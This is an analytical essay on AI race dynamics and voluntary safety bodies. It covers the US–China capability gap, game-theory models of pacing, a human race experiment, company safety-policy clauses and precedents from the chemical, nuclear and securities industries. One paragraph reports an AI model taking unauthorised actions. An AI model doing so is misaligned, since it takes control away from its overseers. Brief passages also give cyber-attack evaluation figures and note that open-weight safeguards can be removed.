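Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly level with current American models, but the model did worse in CAISI's private testing, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI also found that the gap was widening, while the company Artificial Analysis found it steady on its own index. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda.

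A single release can upset these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months until Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of coding and came third in the Artificial Analysis ranking. By September it had dropped to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX (The Korea Times: *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

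Kimi K3 was not close to the frontier in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two government institutes, reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 known software flaws, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so about 20 times.

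In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3% on the benchmark LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). That gap is hard to convert into months because scores tend to bunch near the top of a test. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Four to nine months seems a reasonable range for how far Chinese models trail American ones at the end of 2026, and the gap in hacking is more likely to be near the top of that range.

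These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, so they understate the gap when the leader holds back its newest model, as Anthropic did with Mythos for several months.

An outsider several months behind can still be dangerous, because a model doesn't have to be the most advanced to help a criminal. Epoch AI reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

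A safety body's caution mostly just delays this kind of danger. Members can withhold a hacking model from the public while defenders repair their software, but UK AISI estimates that a comparable open-weight model will arrive four to seven months later. Users can then remove that model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

### Copying, distillation and chips

A follower can make progress more cheaply than a leader because it knows what works and can copy some of it. One form of copying is distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that by September,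 Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from the company's own changes to the architecture.

The leaders have since become harder to copy. A source told Reuters that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation.

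Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation will soon slow the refinement of existing models, while limits on computing power will slow the large training runs behind new flagships. A US rule that took effect in November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. In that case, its Kimi K4 might arrive in mid-2027.

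Chinese chips could close some of this shortfall. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

Anthropic argued in a paper on the year 2028 that democracies must stay ahead in AI. In the paper's favourable scenario, the United States closes the loopholes in chip exports and distillation and gains a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so the paper is better read as advocacy than as a neutral forecast.

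If the leaders slow down, a follower that depends on copying their models will slow down too, because it will have less to copy. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and stops for three months. A fully independent follower would cut the lead to one month. If half of the follower's progress came from copying and that half stopped at once, the lead would still be two and a half months. The newsletter mtslive makes this argument for the American companies as a group, suggesting that they could slow the frontier and keep their lead, though it admits that this is speculative. The follower could also keep copying older models for a while, so the benefit would not be immediate.

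### Does partial restraint make things worse?

In its June essay, quoted by Felstead, Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". If only one company paused, that would mainly change who was in front.

This could happen in the earlier example if the outsider were unusually careless. Suppose again that only the first developer to build AGI matters, but the outsider has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it is first. Each of the other nine has a 5% chance if it races and a 1% chance if it slows down and takes care. If all ten race and each is equally likely to win, the total risk is 7.5%. If the nine slow down, the total risk is 1% + 29% × *w*, where *w* is again the outsider's chance of being first. Once *w* passes about 22%, the members' caution raises the total risk. When *w* is 60%, the risk is about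 18%.

The result depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If each developer can cause one independently, the same numbers give a 56% risk when everyone races and a 36% risk when the nine are careful, however fast the outsider goes.

The result also depends on caution slowing the members down. If they could reduce their own risk from 5% to 3% without losing time, the total risk in the winner-only case would fall from 7.5% to 5.7%. Protecting model weights from theft might even lengthen their lead, unless the work delayed training, as it did at Anthropic.

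The outsider may also become more careful if the members stop racing against it. In the earlier example with nine united members and one outsider, suppose the nine commit to full safety. The outsider then wins about six times in ten, but the risk of disaster falls from 33% to about 25% because the outsider can win while keeping more of its own precautions. This assumes that the outsider understands the danger and wants to avoid it. An outsider that underestimates the danger might not become more careful.

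For people who accept that outsiders could catch up, the practical rule is to slow down by no more than the lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as saying that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead over authoritarian states, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before the United States could relax, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks much of the fear rests on things that would matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot make up for a lack of chips.

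A single 90-day wait would still leave members one to six months ahead of Chinese developers, who are four to nine months behind, even if those developers kept up their full speed. The same wait would let an American outsider that started two months behind take the lead. So Amodei's rule gives members a fair amount of room to delay if the only outsiders are Chinese, and almost none if Meta or SpaceX is racing too.

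Amodei also argues that a careful company can act without everyone else and start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. The evidence for this is Amodei's own account. Amodei concedes that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

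Partial restraint therefore looks worthwhile against accidents and misuse, where each careful developer removes its own share of the danger. The argument that restraint does harm is strongest when careful developers delay for a long time while a close and much more careless rival keeps going. Such a rival may not exist. Meta is close, but its model did better than Google's on CheatBench. The Chinese developers are months behind and, for now, short of chips.

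## Would members keep to the rules while an outsider races?

A member that cared only about profit would probably drop strict rules once an outsider raced, unless it thought the risk of disaster outweighed the business it was losing. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests the same, but the teams in its model choose their precautions once and never revise them. Real developers watch each other and change course, so a member might start out careful and give up later, or an outsider might slow down after seeing the members do so. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which either can happen.

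### A race against a moving threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is its total progress so far. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The safety threshold is the current level of safety research.

No disaster can happen while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can happen at any time, and the danger can grow as the firm moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if one of them had been careful. The firms can avoid all danger by pacing, which here means moving along the threshold together at speed *g*.

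A firm with capability *A*, facing a rival with capability *B*, earns profit at the rate

*e*<sup>α*A* − β*B*</sup>

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm that gains 0.1 units of capability earns 22% more, and an equal gain by its rival cuts its earnings by about 10%. α is always larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

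Development costs nothing in the model, so a firm's only reason to slow down is the risk of disaster, and it counts only the profits it would lose itself. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

The last ingredient is the hazard, the rate at which disasters arrive. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that raced for one unit of time would face a 59% chance of disaster. Because the hazard may rise as capability pulls away from safety, Fudenberg and Koh boil it down to one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing forever exactly as valuable as it is under the changing one. In symbols, it equals

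1/*R* − (*r* − α + β)

where *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits and *R* is what a firm earns, in total and in multiples of its starting profit rate, if both race forever from the threshold.

### Three regimes

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both slow from racing to pacing, each makes 1 − *g* less progress per unit of time, which lowers its profit growth by (1 − *g*)α. Its rival's slowdown raises its profit growth by (1 − *g*)β. Pacing together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β) overall, and it is worth doing if the effective hazard is higher than that. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the full (1 − *g*)α.

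These two costs are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main result. The middle column uses their example, in which α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both firms race, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing from a level start |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and both pacing are equilibria |
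| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless is not |

Between the cutoffs, two level firms would both rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Like the companies in Worley's example, they would hold back only if they trusted each other. Below the lower cutoff, trust doesn't help, because each firm does better by racing than it would even under perfect cooperation.

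Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.4 and 0.8, so a constant hazard of 0.9 moves from the middle regime to the top one. Patience also helps if the hazard grows during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years.

Pacing can fail if it starts too late. If capability is already far above the threshold, the firms have a long wait before safety catches up, and their existing models stay dangerous throughout. When capability is far enough above the threshold, the firms do better to keep racing, even at a hazard level where they could have paced had they started at the threshold. Nobody knows where the real threshold is, so it is hard to say whether a safety body founded in 2027 would be early or late.

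The numbers in the example are illustrative. A discount rate of 3, which Fudenberg and Koh also assume, would make a dollar received one unit of time from now worth five cents today. To put the cutoffs into rough business terms, suppose racing firms' profits grow by 45% a quarter, as Anthropic's revenue did in the third quarter of 2026, and that safety research allows half that speed. If everyone slows down for one quarter, each firm's profits end up 17% lower than if everyone had raced. If the firm never makes up the difference, pacing together is worthwhile only if a quarter of racing carries more than a 17% risk of disaster. A firm that slows down alone would lose 31%, assuming that β is again half of α.

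Even Hubinger's estimate of the danger, more than 10% over a decade, is far below either figure. The calculation is crude because some of the growth had nothing to do with new models, and a company that falls behind may later catch up. Accounting for either would lower the thresholds. But the calculation does show why it is hard to slow down fast-growing companies by appealing only to their profits.

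### An outsider that never slows down

The model has two firms and no membership, so any conclusion about a voluntary body is an inference. The simplest way to apply the model is to treat the members as a single leading firm and the outsider as the other firm. Suppose the outsider always races, perhaps because it thinks the danger is small.

Fudenberg and Koh work through such a case at an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader starts exactly at the threshold, a tenth of a unit ahead of the outsider. If it slows to the pace of safety, the outsider catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then there is no danger, but the leader's profit doesn't grow, because the outsider's progress cancels the benefit of the leader's own. Once the outsider passes the threshold, the leader can no longer keep the world safe by holding back, so it races too. The leader earns 0.3396 times its starting profit rate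 this way and 0.3448 times if it races from the beginning, so it chooses to race immediately.

The table extends this example to other hazards, using Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. The last column shows what the leader would earn if the outsider agreed to pace after catching up.

| Effective hazard | Leader races at once | Leader slows, then races when caught | Leader slows, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
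| 0.3 | 0.4348 | 0.3890 | 0.3699 |
| 0.6 | 0.3846 | 0.3615 | 0.3699 |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 1.2 | 0.3125 | 0.3219 | 0.3699 |

At a hazard of 0.9, slowing down is the leader's best choice if it expects the outsider to pace eventually, and its worst if it expects the outsider to keep racing. At 0.6, the leader races whatever it expects the outsider to do. Two evenly matched firms would both gain from pacing at that hazard, but this leader would have to give up its lead first.

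At 1.2, which is above the upper cutoff, the leader does better by slowing down even though the outsider never will. This is encouraging for a safety body, but the leader holds back for only 0.2 units of time before it races, because it can keep the frontier at the threshold only while it is ahead. The members would keep to their rules for about as long as it took the outsider to catch them, so a longer lead would mean a longer period of safety.

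In this model, a member that is already behind the outsider has no reason to slow down, because the danger depends only on the most capable firm. The member's caution would cost it money and protect nobody. This conclusion is probably too bleak. If each developer can cause a disaster independently, as in some of the earlier examples, a member that trails the outsider still makes everyone safer by being careful.

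The model also treats the members as one firm. Real members compete with one another, and each gets only part of the benefit when the group stays ahead, so each may be more tempted to race than the model's leader. But a member that breaks the rules may face a penalty or lose the benefits of membership. At a hazard of 0.9, racing earns the leader only 1.5% more than slowing down first, so a fairly small penalty would keep it to the rules for a while. At a hazard of 0.3, racing earns 12% more, so the penalty would need to be larger.

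### Why a promise to pace may need an exception

The members can influence an outsider that would rather pace than see everyone race. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. Between the cutoffs, this threat is credible because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races.

Suppose the two firms are level at the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant 0.9. If the members promise to pace whatever happens, the outsider earns 0.417 by racing and 0.400 by pacing, so it races. If the members would race in response, the outsider earns only 0.345 by racing, so it paces. A rule that forbids members from ever racing would therefore remove the threat that keeps the outsider pacing.

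This result is uncomfortable for a safety body, since carrying out the threat means racing, which the body exists to prevent. The threat also won't deter an outsider that would race anyway. It works best on an outsider that shares the members' view of the danger and can see that they would carry out the threat.

The outsider's own fear of disaster also helps. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so a firm that pauses can count on its rival having some reason to be careful after taking the lead. Fudenberg and Koh use this incentive to put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, under further assumptions about patience and the speed of safety research.

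### Hidden progress

The threat also depends on each firm seeing what its rival has done. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and a rival may not find out for months. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their analysis by assuming that each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys the AI model and starts earning money from it.

A firm that races in secret builds a lead before anyone can respond. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm keeps that lead and the extra profit it brings. The longer the progress stays hidden, the larger the lead grows and the less the threat of retaliation matters.

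With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard of 0.7, pacing survives only if progress stays hidden for at most 0.20 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit is 0.61. Pacing never survives if the hazard is below the lower cutoff. Above the upper cutoff, it survives however long progress stays hidden, because a firm prefers to be careful even against a racer.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. One way they suggest of doing this is to have evaluators such as METR work inside the companies. A body can require its members to admit such evaluators, but an outsider can refuse them. The members would then have to guess what the outsider was building until it released something, which a military laboratory might never do.

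*Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, finds that a leader who sees a close rival becomes less careful. The teams in its model can't respond to each other, so knowing a rival's position can't deter anyone from racing. Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to fit developers that can react within weeks better, but the *Racing to the Precipice* result may be more accurate if one release is likely to settle the whole race.

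### People in a race game

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model always work out their best move. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of volunteers play companies in a technological race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 471 people online. Of these, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338.

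In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in every round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

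From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90%. After seeing this prediction fail, they added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, where the figure was 64%. People's general appetite for risk, measured before the race with a choice between gambles, did not predict their choices.

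The rival's behaviour was a much better predictor. In the fullest statistical model, a player who had just played Safe had 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 65%.

Being behind mattered less. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. A player who plays Safe once against an Unsafe rival falls only half a step behind, so one round would usually have an even smaller effect.

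The paper's title somewhat overstates this finding. The effect of position only just reached statistical significance in the fullest model, and it fell short when the researchers left out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates run slightly the other way, with those in front a little more likely to choose it again. In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, neither position nor the rival's last move was quite significant. They found both patterns by exploring the data after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect.

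The experiment also leaves out much that matters to a safety body. None of the players had promised to play safely, so none had to break a rule or risk their reputation to play recklessly. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an outsider's AI disaster could hurt everyone. The players were individuals competing for a few pounds, with no colleagues, investors or regulators to answer to. Still, their choices fit the middle regime of Fudenberg and Koh's model fairly well, since many seem to have been willing to play safely only if their rival did too. If companies behave similarly, one outsider's recklessness could spread among members even if their view of the danger had not changed.

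In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17% and 83% of the time, compared with 56% for people. The models differed so much in how they reacted to a rival that they are a poor stand-in for human players.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Several developers have written down what they might do if a rival races ahead. The clearest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks.

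The original policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. This promise did not depend on what anyone else was doing. It remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which ruled out training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

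Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave up its unconditional promise. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

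Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for the most dangerous models. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter and would probably require security that could stop even well-funded attackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone.

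An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
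| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A single competitor that is close behind and has weak safeguards is enough to release Anthropic from both of the appendix's commitments to delay, because Anthropic would then have no clear lead and could not say that every competitor is careful. Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence for either commitment to apply, so even a well-founded suspicion that a secretive laboratory was close might have the same effect.

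Anthropic's commitments resemble the behaviour of a firm in the middle regime of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic commits to slowing down if it is far ahead or if everyone else is careful, but makes no promise if someone else is racing. The policy still allows it to pause in that case, and Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

The old promise was also less firm than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It made that warning the main principle of the rewritten policy.

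### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. These rules apply unless OpenAI changes them, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once their conditions are met.

The exception is in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It would first have to do several things:

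- confirm that the risks had really changed
- admit publicly that it was making an adjustment
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm

OpenAI would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published the updated framework in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

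Some of these conditions are useful. A public admission would let outsiders check whether a rival had done what OpenAI described. Because the clause refers to a release, OpenAI could not invoke it because of a rumour about a competitor's internal model.

The requirement not to increase the overall risk is weaker than it looks, because the more harm an outsider has done, the easier it is for OpenAI to meet. If the outsider has already released a model that helps criminals break into computer networks, a second model with slightly better safeguards may add little danger, since the criminals can use the first one. The argument is weaker for accidents, because a second poorly controlled model can cause an accident of its own.

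The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework warned that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. This clause was looser than OpenAI's because it set out no steps that the company had to take first.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also the three companies planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If their body copied the competitor clauses from their own policies, a single careless release by an outsider could loosen the rules for all the founders at once. Without those clauses, each founder might prefer to leave rather than stay bound by the body's rules while it fell behind.

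As a compromise, the body rather than each member could decide when an outsider's conduct justifies looser rules. It could start with OpenAI's conditions and have an independent auditor check whether they are met. Members would keep some ability to respond, so the threat in Fudenberg and Koh's model would remain, but no member could use a rival's conduct as an excuse unless others had examined it.

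### Anthropic slows down alone

Anthropic was more cautious in 2026 than its policy required. In November it chose to delay training for six weeks, though no rival had agreed to do the same. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to Mathur. Anthropic's promise to delay when it was clearly in the lead would hardly have required this, since the leading American companies were so close together.

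A similar pause had taken place earlier that year, when Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks over the summer (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The pause followed two incidents, in one of which its Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic moved staff to security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

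Even a company that cared only about profit might delay training to protect its model weights, since a thief could wipe out its lead. The models of racing firms leave out this benefit because they don't include theft. But Anthropic's alignment work protects everyone, and Amodei writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs are too high for a company that does count other people's losses.

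Anthropic also loses less from a delay if Amodei's "Race to the Top" works and other companies follow its example. Similarly, a leader in the model gains from slowing down when its rival will eventually slow down too.

Neither pause was a test of what Anthropic would do against a reckless outsider. OpenAI, its closest rival, was showing some restraint too, having paused training and withheld a release of its own. Both companies kept developing and selling models throughout, and the delays were short enough that Anthropic could expect to stay near the front.

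A safety body would need more than this, because it asks its members to commit before they know what an outsider will do. Anthropic has declined to make that kind of promise since February, and its November delay did not include one. The company alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin, which *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes. It could therefore slow down while its rivals were careful and speed up again as soon as one of them began to race.

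## What happened in other industries where joining was optional?

Older industries have run voluntary safety schemes for decades, with very different results. The American chemical industry's programme attracted heavy polluters and may have done nothing to reduce their emissions. Every American nuclear operator joined a much stricter body. Stockbrokers could stay out of their industry's body until Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. Every country eventually joined a treaty to protect the ozone layer. The nuclear body and the treaty reached full membership largely because staying out was expensive.

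### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms shared the blame for careless ones. In October 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care.

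The association made the programme a condition of membership, so a company could avoid it by not joining. Nash points out that a firm outside a trade association still gets many of the benefits, such as the results of its lobbying.

Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes specified procedures rather than results. The pollution code required members to keep reducing waste without saying by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

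King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the factories. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit. They compared each factory with that estimate, so a company did not look bad just because it was big or was in a dirty industry.

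Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that analysis could only detect changes in firms that joined or left after 1990, and few did. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to conclude that membership slowed companies' improvement, but they are more confident that it did not speed it up. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

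Toxic emissions fell by almost half across the industry. Non-members cleaned up faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined. Members had some protection from criticism, because after an accident they could point to their membership as evidence that they had followed accepted practice.

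That protection may explain who joined. Large, well-known companies that mainly made chemicals were more likely to be members, as one would expect, since they suffered most from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to be members, a pattern economists call adverse selection. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this as a separate problem from free riding because it brings in poor performers seeking protection.

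In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared Responsible Care with programmes in three other industries. They found that even a modest threat of expulsion, if credible, seemed enough to prevent adverse selection. So a penalty that drives members out may improve a body even though it creates outsiders, as long as the expelled firms can't do much damage on their own.

Two later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, both from 2013, compared members' plants with similar plants belonging to other firms between 1988 and 2001. In one study, membership raised toxic pollution by about 16%. In the other, it reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every hundred plants. Both results could easily be true. An accident can destroy equipment, kill workers and make the news, so a company has its own reasons to prevent one and its competitors have reasons to help, whereas routine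 emissions rarely cause a company that much trouble.

*The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* examines the danger that free riding can drive members out of a programme until it collapses. Responsible Care grew, however, and King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to get away from dirty ones. Membership required so little of them that they had little reason to leave.

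The association had tightened the programme by 2002, replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding compulsory security rules with third-party checks, according to the industry's reply to its critics in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing in the trade press, also describes compulsory audits. King later concluded in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that programmes work better when outsiders check compliance and when campaign groups or the threat of regulation can discipline members.

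### Nuclear power: hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission criticised the operators' training and management as well as the government's regulator, and by the end of the year US nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Membership was voluntary, but every nuclear utility joined.

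*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains this mainly by the utilities' shared fate. Another serious accident anywhere might have led the government to close every plant in the country, including the well-run ones. The Price-Anderson Act also required the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident caused more damage than the plant's own insurance covered. At the time of Three Mile Island, this contribution was limited to $5 million per reactor.

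Insurance made staying out even harder. The industry's mutual insurer required its customers to belong to INPO and used the institute's assessments in setting premiums. A utility could in theory have refused to join, but it would have had to find other insurance for a plant worth billions of dollars.

INPO membership cost utilities money and could embarrass their chief executives. The institute sent teams, often including engineers from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. The grades were confidential, but the institute's president disclosed them to the assembled chief executives at a private annual meeting, so an executive whose plant had done badly was in the room when the others found out.

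Embarrassment was not always enough, and INPO needed the government's help to get its way at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year INPO's president told the utility's leaders that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the utility's two top executives soon left.

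King and Lenox also compare INPO with Responsible Care. They report that INPO twice gave its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They quote Rees's description of the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An INPO inspector could threaten a member with something much worse than expulsion, and the regulator could act against a utility whether or not it belonged to INPO.

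Rees considers INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and American plants did become much more reliable in the 1980s. The regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Neither INPO nor the regulator prevented serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor.

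Most of the utilities were also local monopolies whose prices the states controlled, so a plant that closed for repairs did not lose its customers to a faster rival. In terms of the participation condition, a utility gave up almost no chance of winning by joining INPO. Facing little competition also made utilities willing to tell one another about their mistakes.

### Stockbrokers: 45 years of choice

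In 1938, Congress authorised a self-regulatory body for brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges. The body, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), later became part of FINRA. Brokers did not have to join, but members could give non-members only the prices and terms that they gave the public (Jennings, 1964, *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry*). This made staying out impractical for most brokers, because they did much of their business with other brokers.

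By the end of 1962 the NASD had 4,771 members, or 83% of the brokers registered with their federal regulator, the SEC. The firms that refused to join included large sellers of mutual funds and of shares in property ventures. The threat of losing members' discounts worked on most brokers, but not on these firms, because they sold directly to the public and didn't need the discounts.

Those firms also faced lighter rules. They only had to register with the SEC, while members had to follow the association's standards of conduct and, from 1956, new members had to pass an exam. After a large study of the markets, the SEC asked Congress in 1963 to make membership compulsory. The Senate agreed, but the final law of 1964 was a compromise. *Federal Securities Regulation* (Shea, 1965) explains that a broker could either join the NASD or accept equivalent regulation directly from the SEC.

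Under the compromise, a broker could no longer escape regulation by staying out of the NASD. Brokers that objected to joining could choose direct regulation instead. Some that belonged to insurance companies feared that Wall Street firms would dominate the NASD and ignore their needs. By 1983 only 12% of eligible brokers were still under direct regulation, according to Shad (1983), the SEC's chairman at the time.

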